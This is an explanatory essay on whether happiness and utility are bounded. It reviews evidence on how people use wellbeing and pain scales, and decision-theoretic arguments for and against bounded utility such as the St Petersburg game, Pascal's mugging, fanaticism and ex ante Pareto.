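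The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025). Kaiser and Lepinteur asked adults in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and then to move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The spacing was scored on an index that is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole line. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174. About 36 per cent said they had wanted equal gaps, and hardly anyone scored above 0.5. A scale on which each gap was twice as large as the last would score 0.51, and one with each gap ten times as large would score 0.89.

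People therefore seem to use the scale in a roughly linear way, at least by their own account. But the sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, so the task could not measure how much happiness might lie beyond a person's 10. When Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 published papers on wellbeing, they found that plausible departures from linearity almost never reversed the direction of the main statistically significant results, but could substantially change the relative size of effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, likewise argues that researchers may be justified in comparing average wellbeing even if the scales aren't linear. Whether happiness levels off depends on the relative size of differences, for which the evidence is less secure.

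### A constant rating with growing happiness

People may also change what they mean by a 10. Suppose that a woman always rates her happiness as a share of the greatest happiness she considers realistic, and that her idea of what is realistic expands as her life improves:

| Year | Actual happiness | Happiness she would rate as 10 | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 8 |
| 10 | 80 | 100 | 8 |
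| 20 | 160 | 200 | 8 |

Her happiness has quadrupled, but her ratings suggest that it stopped rising before the survey began. She would give the same ratings if she had adapted to her better circumstances and felt no happier. To distinguish the two, a researcher could ask her in year 20 to rate year 1 on her current scale. If her scale has stretched, she should answer 2 instead of 8.

Plant cites two studies that used people's memories in a similar way. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik showed members of a long-running German survey nine patterns of rising, falling or steady satisfaction, and asked which best matched their own past. Their choices roughly agreed with the ratings they had given over the years. Kaiser found that about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their lives had improved or worsened since the previous year while their ratings implied the opposite. Even if changes in the scale had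 caused all of these contradictions, the main findings on factors such as income and unemployment would have kept their direction.

Large changes in the scale therefore seem uncommon in ordinary life. But Plant expects people to move the ends of their scales when they encounter something better or worse than they had ever experienced or imagined. Researchers would hope to use those same experiences to learn whether happiness has a ceiling.

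### Ratings as logarithms of feeling

*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy) points out that if ratings are roughly linear, the usual scales imply that people's most intense experiences are at most about ten times as intense as their mildest. It suggests that the true range is far wider. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) had already proposed that ratings compress the range, so each extra point multiplies the intensity of the feeling instead of adding a fixed amount.

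Part of his evidence comes from people who designed pain scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt rated insect stings from 1 to 4, and said that ten honey bee stings, rated 2, equalled one harvester ant sting, rated 3. If each point multiplies the pain by ten, a sting rated 4 is a thousand times as bad as one rated 1. The KIP scale for cluster headaches runs from 0 to 10, and its users' guide describes a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. If each point multiplies the pain by the same factor, that factor is about 1.6, and a 10 is about 63 times as intense as a 1.

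These figures are rough descriptions, not measurements. Schmidt's comparison is also ambiguous. Someone who would accept ten bee stings to avoid one ant sting may be counting how long the pain lasts or how much of the body it affects, so the ant sting may not feel ten times as intense at any moment.

Gómez-Emilsson also surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 97 responses after removing those that seemed to come from bots. Participants listed their three most pleasant and three most painful experiences, and estimated how many times better or worse the top one was than the second. A quarter said their worst experience was at least four times as bad as their second worst. If these people rated their worst experience a 10, their second worst would be at most 2.5 on a linear scale, but could be as high as 9.4 on a scale where each point multiplies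 intensity by ten.

He compared the survey answers with simulated lives. When the badness of a person's days followed a bell curve, the worst day was never more than about 1.3 times as bad as the second worst. When the logarithm of badness followed a bell curve, much larger ratios were common, as in the survey. The comparison depends on the settings he chose, and he acknowledges that some other bell curves might also produce large ratios.

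The survey has more serious weaknesses, some of which Gómez-Emilsson acknowledges. He didn't tell participants whether to consider the worst minute or the worst month of their lives, or whether to count physical pain, grief or both. The death of a father was the most common answer for pain, and people may call it many times worse than a broken arm because grief lasts longer and changes more of their lives. One of the four questions about ratios contained a mistake, so he discarded its answers. The other three asked for numbers, so they have the same problem as Stevens's ratings of lights and sounds. An answer like "ten times worse" depends on how a person uses numbers as well as on what they felt, and it can also be a figure of speech.

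Kaiser and Lepinteur's sliders provide some evidence against tenfold steps, but they measured life satisfaction, which is a judgement about one's circumstances. People might use a pain scale differently.

Gómez-Emilsson also relies on Weber's law. For pleasure and pain, he favours the interpretation that the feeling itself keeps growing while people become worse at detecting small differences between intense feelings. The other interpretation is that the senses compress a stimulus before a person feels it. Plant objects that the Weber–Fechner law relates a stimulus to an experience, not an experience to a rating, and that inferring the law from ratings assumes that ratings are linear in experience. Fechner instead assumed that just-noticeable differences are equal steps in experience. Neither assumption supports the claim that people compress their feelings when they rate them.

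Even if Gómez-Emilsson is right, a wide range can still have a limit. The worst pain could be a thousand or a million times as bad as the mildest and still be the worst possible. His proposal would put the ceiling much higher than a 0-to-10 scale suggests, but it wouldn't show that there is no ceiling.

### Just-noticeable differences as units of welfare

A unit of feeling would help settle how much worse one pain is than another. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit. He treated all such increases as equal, whatever the pleasure and whoever felt it.

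Ng argued for this unit in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). He started from what he called finite sensibility, the fact that people can't detect arbitrarily small differences in how well off they are. He added the principle that if at least half the members of a group prefer one outcome and none prefers the other, the first is better for the group. Suppose that a policy gives Ann a gain she can just notice and Ben a loss slightly too small for him to notice. Ann prefers the policy and Ben is indifferent, so the policy is better for the two of them. The same is true if Ann and Ben swap places. Both results can hold only if a just-noticeable difference counts equally for each of them. Ng concluded that social welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, measured in just-noticeable differences.

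"Finite" here describes the size of the steps. Steps of a fixed size can continue without limit, so finite sensibility doesn't imply that welfare is bounded.

Counting steps also gives very different results from Gómez-Emilsson's proposal. Suppose that people can just notice a 5 per cent increase in the intensity of a pain:

| Increase in intensity | Number of just-noticeable differences | Amount of intensity added |
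|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 47 | 9 |
| From 10 to 100 | 47 | 90 |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 47 | 900 |

In Edgeworth's and Ng's units, all three increases are equally bad. If badness is proportional to intensity, the last is a hundred times as bad as the first. As with Fechner's scale of sensation, discrimination experiments can't show which view is right.

The unit also depends on how finely people can tell feelings apart. If someone learned to notice differences of 2.5 per cent, there would be 93 steps between 1 and 10 instead of 47. The pain at each end would feel the same as before, but the difference between the two would count for about twice as much. It's hard to believe that learning to notice smaller differences makes a headache twice as important to cure. Ng could reply that we have no better way to compare feelings between people. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the unit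 measures how much a feeling matters.

### Moments, lives and populations

Even if momentary happiness has a limit, perhaps because the brain does, that wouldn't by itself limit how good a life can be. If an hour can contain at most 10 units of happiness, a life of 80 years, or about 700,000 hours, can contain at most 7 million. A life of 800 years could contain ten times as much, and a billion such lives could contain a billion times as much as one. Rayo and Becker's bound on happiness is likewise a limit on what an agent feels at one time.

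A limit on how good a moment can be implies a limit on the value of a whole world only if extra hours and extra people eventually count for less, or if there can only be so many of them. The second condition is a claim about what the universe allows. It would limit how much value anyone could obtain, but someone could accept it and still hold that twice as many happy lives would be twice as good if they were possible.

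Limiting how much extra people count isn't enough to bound the value of a world either. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* follows an earlier argument by the same writer that each additional person adds less value as the population grows. A reader pointed out that this leaves the value of a single life unlimited. A stranger who could not tempt the writer with an enormous number of happy copies of Alice could still offer one enormously happy copy. A bound therefore needs limits on how good moments can be and on how they add up, both within lives and across them.

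### The argument from introspection

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offers a more direct argument for a bound on all value at once, alongside Vann McGee's betting argument, which doesn't depend on psychology. The writer imagines an ideal utopia and then tries to improve it by adding happy people, making one person extremely happy, or increasing anything else the writer values. Each change seems to bring the world closer to an optimum. If the writer's values were unbounded, the argument goes, some further change would always make the world substantially better. An agent that valued only paperclips could always make such an improvement by adding more paperclips.

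One reader found this more persuasive than the mathematics, and the writer agreed that starting with it might have been better. The writer also admits having little idea how many people would report the same experience.

The comparison with paperclips leaves out values that have diminishing returns but no upper limit. Suppose that successive improvements to a utopia add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These amounts shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any number. If the nth improvement adds 1/n^1.1 instead, the sum never exceeds about 10.6.

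The tenth improvement adds 0.1 in the unbounded case and 0.08 in the bounded case. The unbounded sum takes about 22,000 improvements to pass the bounded sum's limit. Nobody could tell the two apart by imagining a few dozen changes to a utopia, or by noticing that each matters less than the one before. Such introspection can be evidence for compression, but it covers too few improvements to show a bound.

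The reader who liked the argument also asked why another happy life, or another day of happiness, should add less utility than the last. Apart from the feeling that goodness levels off, the post's main reason for a bound is that it avoids certain paradoxes. This might be a good reason to adopt a bound, but it doesn't explain the feeling. At least three explanations of the feeling don't require value to have a limit.

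### Other reasons for an imagined plateau

Life may be able to improve beyond what people can imagine. Gómez-Emilsson argues that people in an ordinary state of mind imagine great happiness by rearranging experiences they already know, and so see little room for anything much better. He compares describing extreme bliss to someone who can't feel pleasure with describing colours to someone who has never seen any. Some of the parents in his survey wrote that they had not known they could feel what they felt when their first child was born. If they had imagined the best possible life a year earlier, they would have underestimated how good it could be.

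This explanation predicts that the plateau will rise as people have better experiences, whereas a fixed limit on value would not move. The parents' reports suggest that the plateau does sometimes rise, although people who say they never knew such happiness was possible may only be expressing how strongly they feel. A rising plateau could also be approaching a real limit.

People may also imagine getting used to the utopia. Plant notes that reported happiness tends to return to its earlier level within a few years of a marriage, but only partly recovers after a person becomes unemployed or disabled. Someone who imagines a hundredth year in paradise may therefore picture a pleasant but ordinary day. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raised this worry about the intuition that a person who is always happy, or has everything worth having, can't become better off. The intuition may come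 more from the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency to drift back to one's usual level of happiness, than from any limit on how good happiness can be.

Adaptation limits how much happiness an improvement produces, but it doesn't limit the value of that happiness. A study could test whether adaptation influences people's judgments by stipulating that the inhabitants never get used to anything, so the hundredth year feels as fresh as the first. If further improvements then seem more valuable, the original sense that value levels off was partly a prediction about the inhabitants' moods. People may not be able to follow the stipulation, though, since they have never met anyone like that.

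The third explanation is that people become satiated with each kind of good, but not with new kinds. Suppose that an amount x of any one kind of good is worth x/(1 + x), which stays below 1 however large x is. The total value of five kinds, such as friendship, music, knowledge, adventure and rest, could then never exceed 5. A sixth kind would raise the limit to 6. If there were always another kind to discover, the total value would have no limit, even though the value of each kind would stay below 1.

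Someone who pictures a utopia usually starts with a list of familiar goods and improves them until little seems missing. People who lived before writing could not have put novels on their lists. If this is why goodness seems to level off, more of a familiar good should feel nearly worthless while a new kind of good feels valuable, and that is roughly how many people respond to variety in ordinary life. Someone who thinks value is bounded can reply that new kinds of good also matter less and less, or that there are only so many of them. If each new kind were worth half as much as the last, the total would be bounded. But we can't learn whether this is so from the feeling that a familiar list is nearly complete.

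Another reader objected that a person with bounded values would face "utility death". As they approached the maximum, they would care less and less about each new thing, until they were too jaded to care about anything. The reader thought that if death can be solved, this problem should be solvable too. The objection treats a small increase in total value as a small amount of enjoyment. Someone near the maximum could enjoy every day as much as ever, but they would lack a strong reason to take risks for something even better. People who are happy with their lives often lack such a reason too.

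Where the bound lies matters for this objection and for the worry that a low bound resembles scope insensitivity. The writer puts it far above any hopes for humanity's future, though not wildly far. It's unclear how the writer could know this through introspection. If the writer's utopias already seem close to an optimum, either the bound is not far above the best future the writer can imagine, or the sense of approaching it comes from something other than being near it.

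### Whether bad things level off too

Bounded values also need a lower limit, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reports that imagined dystopias seem to approach a worst point. One reader suspected that value might be unlimited, "particularly in the negative direction". The writer replied that this view would appeal mainly to people who give suffering more weight than happiness, but the reader answered that it doesn't have to depend on that weighting.

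People may have different intuitions about whether goodness and badness level off. A utopia can seem impossible to improve once nobody in it has anything to complain about, but there is no obvious point at which a dystopia couldn't get worse. In Gómez-Emilsson's survey, participants named 124 kinds of painful experience and only 77 kinds of pleasant ones. This is weak evidence, because the number of kinds doesn't measure their intensity and he sorted the answers into categories himself. The physical argument for a limit on momentary feeling applies equally to pain, since the neurons that signal pain also have a maximum firing rate.

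If goodness has a limit and badness does not, small risks of terrible outcomes can dominate every choice. One example is the value function 1 − e^(−x), where x is positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. A good outcome with x = 10 is worth 0.99995, and no outcome is worth more than 1. A bad outcome with x = −10 is worth about −22,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of it lowers expected value by about 2.2, so the gamble is worse than nothing happening, even if every other possible result is perfect.

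This matters for Pascal's mugging because the stranger in the post's version threatens harm instead of promising a benefit. He says he will create an enormous number of suffering people unless he is given five dollars. A person whose sense of goodness levels off in utopia, but whose sense of badness keeps growing, would have no protection against him.

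## Arguments for and against a bound that do not rest on psychology

The stranger with the wild threat is one of several puzzles that decision theorists have used to argue for bounded utility without relying on evidence about how people perceive or feel. The oldest is the St Petersburg game, which led Bernoulli to propose that utility is logarithmic in wealth.

### Prizes that outgrow any curve

In the game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the average payoff:

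(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum has no limit. A player who cared only about average winnings would therefore pay any finite amount to play, although half of all games pay $2. To someone with logarithmic utility and no other money, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4.

Larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose a game ending on toss n pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars. The first four prizes are $4, $16, $256 and $65,536, and the sixth is about $18 quintillion. The base-2 logarithm of the nth prize is 2ⁿ, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. More generally, if utility has no upper limit, then for every n some prize is worth at least 2ⁿ units of utility, and a game with those prizes has infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this point back at least to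 Karl Menger in 1934. If no prize can be worth more than 100 units, no game can be either.

Infinite expected utility has stranger consequences than a high entrance fee. A game with infinite expected utility is better than any of its possible results, because each result is finite. Tickets to two independent games of this kind are equally good before either game starts. But whatever the first game pays, an agent who played it will then want to trade the winnings for a ticket to the second.

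### Axioms that imply a bound

Continuity, a version of one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains why this rules out unbounded utility. Suppose A is a St Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, B is a modest prize and C is nothing. Any chance of playing A, even one in a trillion, has infinite expected utility and so is better than B. No gamble between A and C is therefore worse than B, which violates Continuity.

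The proof requires a gamble with infinitely many possible results. If every gamble has finitely many results, an agent can satisfy all four conditions with an unbounded utility function, such as the square root of the number of lives saved.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different set of axioms in the 1950s. He derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences between acts with uncertain results. In 1970 Peter Fishburn published a proof that these axioms also imply that utility is bounded, and he credited the proof in essence to Savage.

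The axioms imply that an act is at least as good as another if it is better than every possible result of the other. They also imply that improving a result that has a positive probability makes an act better. These two consequences conflict when we compare a St Petersburg game with a copy whose smallest prize is slightly larger. Each game is better than every possible result of the other, so the two must be equally good. But the copy must also be better, because one of its prizes is larger. A bound prevents this contradiction because it rules out games with infinite expected utility.

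### Favourable bets that add up to a loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that an agent with unbounded utility can lose for certain by accepting bets that are each favourable. In a simple version of his argument, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and offers an infinite list of bets on when that will happen:

| Bet | Loss in units of utility | Gain in units of utility | Average gain |
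|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on toss 2 | 12 if it is on toss 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13 if it is on toss 3 | 39 if it is on toss 4 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 40 if it is on toss 4 | 120 if it is on toss 5 | 1.25 |

The list continues with the same pattern. In each bet, the gain is three times the loss, and each loss is one unit more than the gain in the previous bet. If the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins 12 units from the second bet and loses 13 from the third. Whenever the first tails comes, an agent who has accepted every bet ends up one unit worse off.

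The stakes more than triple from one bet to the next, so the list would eventually have to end if the agent's utility were bounded. The post *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument only requires utility to grow without limit, not to be infinite or linear.

Accepting any finite number of these bets makes sense. An agent who accepts the first four has a 15/16 chance of losing one unit and a 1/32 chance of gaining 120, for an average gain of about 2.8. The loss becomes certain only when the agent accepts infinitely many. In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, McGee concedes that mortals can never accept infinitely many bets, but he would find it surprising if rationality depended on having finitely many choices.

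One reader of the post compared the argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on. If we pair the terms from the beginning, every pair adds 1 and the sum grows without limit, but if we set the first term aside and pair the rest, every pair adds −1. We conclude from this that some infinite sums have no definite value, not that there is a largest whole number. Similarly, McGee's bets may show only that an agent can't judge an infinite package by adding up the average gains of its parts.

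### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007, requires only a single bet with a finite prize. Kosonen discusses a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to help quadrillions of orphans in another dimension.

Suppose a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres, which could otherwise help one orphan, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the stranger is telling the truth. If the stranger promises to help 10²¹ orphans, paying him helps ten orphans on average. Pascal may become more doubtful as the promises get larger, but unless his doubts grow at least as fast as the promises, the stranger can name a number that makes paying the better option.

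If utility is bounded, Pascal can refuse. If helping any number of orphans is at most a million times as good as helping one, he should keep his money whenever the chance of helping them is below one in a million. Kosonen notes that he should still pay some smaller amount, because a tiny chance of an outcome near the limit is worth something. If the limit is extremely high, even that amount could be large.

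### Ways to keep utility unbounded

People who reject a bound can restrict the gambles that an agent has to rank. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms under which every gamble has finite expected utility even though utility need not be bounded. The post *Utility need not be bounded* proposes weakening Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility and treating the St Petersburg game as a special case, but leaves some details of the proofs unfinished. These approaches deal with infinite expectations but not with Pascal's mugging, where the prize is finite.

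Restricting the agent's beliefs can deal with both. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* described an agent that gets one unit of utility from each planet in the universe and believes that the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Its utility has no limit, but its expected utility is 2. The post's writer objected that this requires a strange prejudice against large numbers. Under those beliefs, even a thousand planets would be practically impossible, yet astronomers think our galaxy has billions. Probabilities that fall more slowly would also work, as long as the average number of planets stays finite. Still, it is odd to choose beliefs about the universe to protect a theory of value.

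A third approach is to ignore tiny probabilities. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds. The Count of Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and in 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton chose one in two quadrillion.

The simplest rule for ignoring small probabilities fails because we can divide any outcome into less likely ones. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so an agent that ignored all of them would ignore even a 50% chance of those ten years. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.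 Kosonen also shows that agents who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

The last option is to accept fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a chance of some sufficiently great good, however small the chance. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000. The money could prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the life. But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities, because people often treat even a 1 per cent chance as zero. In one study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

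A common defence of maximising expected utility is that good and bad luck average out in the long run. Kosonen shows that this defence fails for the most extreme gambles. She imagines Satan offering humanity the same bet every fifty years, 20 million times. If a coin lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly until the next toss. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros), but the prize is large enough to make the bet favourable. An agent with unbounded utility, or with a high enough bound, accepts every time and almost certainly causes a billion years of torture.

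### Refusing vast gains near the ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking, because it makes the prize ten times as large and its probability only 0.1 per cent smaller. But after 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night. A bound on value prevents such choices but leads to other implausible ones.

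Anyone with consistent views about these tickets has three options. They can reject at least one of the swaps, accept that the last ticket is better than the first, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call the first option timidity and the second recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't.

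The bounded function of lives saved, N/(N + 1,000,000), shows how extreme timidity can be:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Save a billion lives for certain | 0.999001 |
| Save a trillion lives with a probability of 0.999 | 0.998999 |
| Save any larger number with a probability of 0.999 | Less than 0.999 |

The agent prefers the first option to both of the others. To avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving nobody, it gives up 999 billion further lives, and it would give up any other number. Replacing 1,000,000 in the function with a larger constant produces the same result at larger numbers. Someone who doubts our intuitions about enormous numbers may find that easier to accept.

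Wilkinson objects that such an agent ranks similar gambles differently. It prefers a 0.999 probability of saving a million lives to saving a thousand for certain, but refuses the gamble when both numbers of lives are a million times as large. Wilkinson argues that if every life is worth the same, multiplying the numbers of lives by the same factor shouldn't change which option is better.

The agent can also give up vast gains to avoid a tiny loss. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, which they improve in steps. Each step multiplies the number saved by ten, except in 1 per cent of the winning cases, when a fault makes the raffle save one life fewer than before the step. With the function above, the agent accepts the first eleven steps but refuses the twelfth, from 100 trillion lives to a quadrillion. It gives up a 9.9 per cent chance of saving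 900 trillion more people to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of saving one fewer. The extra lives would add about 0.00000000089 to its expected utility, and the one life lost would take away about 0.000000001.

A lower limit has similar effects. In Kosonen's example, an agent chooses between two gambles on a coin toss. The second gamble creates far more unhappy lives than the first if the coin lands heads, but gives one more person a lollipop if it lands tails. If the unhappy lives in the first gamble already bring utility close to its lower limit, the agent prefers the second gamble because of the lollipop.

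### The objection from ancient Egypt

How close the world is to the ceiling depends on everything of value that it contains, including things that nobody can now change. Suppose that utility follows the same function, with N now standing for the number of good lives that ever exist. An agent can add a million good lives for certain, or take an even chance of adding three million:

| Good lives that already exist | Expected utility of a million more for certain | Expected utility of an even chance of three million more | Better option |
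|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | Certainty |
| One billion | 0.9990020 | 0.9990025 | Gamble |

Before deciding, this agent would have to find out how many good lives people led in the past, for example in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that the right choice today should depend on ancient events that are the same whichever option the agent takes. Philosophers have used this objection against theories of population ethics since at least 1981, and Wilkinson applies it to theories of risk.

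One family of bounded curves partly avoids the objection. With the function 1 − e^(−x), a known amount of past value shrinks every difference in utility by the same factor, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. But this function has no lower limit, and no increasing function with both an upper and a lower limit preserves the ranking in this way.

The agent could instead apply its utility function only to the difference that its own action makes. Its choices would then depend on whether it counts two decisions in a row as one action or two. If it counts them as two, the gains from the first are part of the past when it makes the second.

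Bounded utility can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that its happy history is forged. If the history is true, utility is already close to its bound, and a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore prefer an act that helps a few people if the history is false, which is very unlikely, to one that helps everyone alive if it is true.

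Wilkinson also considers agents who reject fanaticism but don't let a known past affect their choices. He shows that if they are uncertain enough about how much value the past contained, a risky option can be at least as likely as a safe one to reach any given level of total value. The risky option must then be better, according to a principle called stochastic dominance. But such agents also know that if they learned exactly how much value the past contained, they would no longer think the risky option better, whatever the amount. An agent that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function avoids this inconsistency, because learning about the past can change how it ranks the options.

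Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that fanatics face some of these general difficulties too. A similar problem arises with two St Petersburg tickets. Neither ticket is better before the games are played, but whatever the first game pays, a fanatic will want to trade the winnings for the second ticket.

### Rejecting what is better for everyone

Bounded utility can also conflict with ex ante Pareto, the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for some. "Ex ante" means we judge the gambles before anyone knows the result.

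Suppose a million people can either have one unit of well-being each for certain, or face a single coin toss that gives all of them three units or none. The gamble gives each person 1.5 units on average, so if a gamble is good for a person in proportion to the average well-being it gives them, the gamble is better for everyone. But an agent that applies the function above to total well-being gives the certain option a utility of 0.5 and the gamble only 0.375, so it chooses the option that is worse for everyone.

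Kosonen proves that the conflict remains even if people should be cautious about their own well-being as well. Suppose that a gamble is better for Alice, and would also be better overall if she were the only person. Add a large number of people who will have excellent lives if the gamble would win and neutral lives if it would lose, whether or not Alice takes it. If she takes it and wins, her gain adds almost nothing because total well-being is already close to the ceiling, but if she loses, her loss counts in full. With enough other people, the gamble becomes worse overall, although it is still better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

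This conflict follows from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individual and overall value both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For a fixed group of people whose utilities are bounded, the sum is bounded too. But if each additional person counts equally and there is no limit to how many people there could be, the sum has no limit.

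Requiring the Pareto conditions to hold only approximately doesn't help the case for a bound much. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if violations of these conditions never exceed a certain size, overall utility differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that size. So the further a bounded function is from every such sum, the larger the violations must be.

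Ex ante Pareto is itself open to question. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify the person. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben gets a prize, Ann has an even chance of getting it, but "the winner" is certain to get it. Without rules about which descriptions count, the principle gives inconsistent results.

Ignoring small probabilities violates ex ante Pareto too. Kosonen's example is a person who fires a gun into the air to excite a crowd. Each person enjoys it and has only a negligible chance of being hit, but the falling bullet will almost certainly hit someone. If negligible chances don't count, firing the gun is better for each person, although it is clearly worse overall. Kosonen therefore doesn't think the principle favours ignoring small probabilities over having a bound.

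### Bounded goodness and bounded attitudes to risk

An agent can believe that a billion good lives are exactly a thousand times as good as a million and still rank gambles with a bounded function. A comment on *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests the arctangent of total welfare, a function that never exceeds about 1.57. Total welfare, which has no limit, still measures how good an outcome is, and the arctangent determines which risks the agent takes.

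We can distinguish a bound on decision utility from a bound on goodness only if we can measure goodness without referring to gambles, for example by counting lives of equal quality. John Broome has suggested that we may have no such measure. In his view, saying that two improvements are equally large may mean only that they count equally when we weigh them against each other under uncertainty. If so, a bound on decision utility is also a bound on goodness.

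For someone who distinguishes decision utility from how good outcomes are, the arguments from the St Petersburg game, Savage's axioms and McGee's bets support at most a bound on decision utility. They give no reason to think that further lives eventually stop making the world much better. But the distinction doesn't change what the agent chooses. It still prefers a billion lives for certain to a 0.999 probability of any larger number. It would explain this by saying that it won't take the risk, rather than that the extra lives hardly matter.

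Whether an attitude to risk can explain this depends on the theory of risk. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a separate function r represents how much weight an agent gives to probabilities. A gamble that yields a prize of utility u with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth r(p) × u. As long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough prize still outweighs any sure good. An agent that follows this theory can avoid fanaticism only if utility is bounded, and the theory makes it hard to explain such a bound as caution about risk.

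### Which principles an agent has to give up

Fanatics face the St Petersburg problem even if they reject expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas start with any good prize. If fanaticism is true, there is a second prize so great that a one-in-two chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so great that a one-in-four chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these prizes with these probabilities is better than every one of its results. To avoid this conclusion, a fanatic with transitive preferences has to reject the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its result would be at least as good whatever happened. Under the same assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain.

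An agent with transitive preferences therefore has to accept these consequences or refuse one of the devil's swaps. Accepting fanaticism doesn't fully answer the objection from ancient Egypt either. Kosonen shows that stochastic dominance is inconsistent with a general principle of separability, which requires agents to ignore whatever their choices don't affect. The two principles conflict whether or not an agent accepts a bound.

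The theorems require bounded utility only for agents that satisfy all the axioms and must rank gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. An agent that gives up Continuity, or leaves some of these gambles unranked, can have unbounded utility. The axioms also don't determine how high a bound should be. An agent can satisfy Savage's axioms whether its utility nearly reaches its limit at ten lives saved or at 10¹⁰⁰.

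## From how people judge to what an agent should value

The arguments from axioms and bets apply to an agent however it perceives quantity. The argument from psychology takes a different route to a bound, and it is easier to assess with every premise written out:

1. The larger an amount gets, the less each further unit adds to people's judgements of how good it is.
2. Judgements that grow in this way have an upper limit.
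3. A limit on people's judgements is a limit on what they value.
4. An agent should value things as people do.
5. So an agent's ideal value function has an upper limit.

If the first four statements are true, so is the fifth, and a parallel argument about bad things would give a lower limit. The evidence for compression is good, though there are exceptions, such as the judgements of wars, which rose almost in proportion to deaths per day. The other premises are harder to defend.

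### From compression to a ceiling

Researchers can ask about only finitely many amounts, and people's answers are never perfectly precise. This is enough to leave the question of a ceiling open. Compare the natural logarithm of 1 + N with the function

f(N) = (1 − (1 + N)^(−0.001)) / 0.001.

As N grows, (1 + N)^(−0.001) shrinks towards zero, so f(N) approaches 1,000 but never exceeds it. The logarithm has no limit.

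| Lives, N | Natural logarithm of 1 + N | f(N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 206 |
| 10^1000 | 2,303 | 900 |

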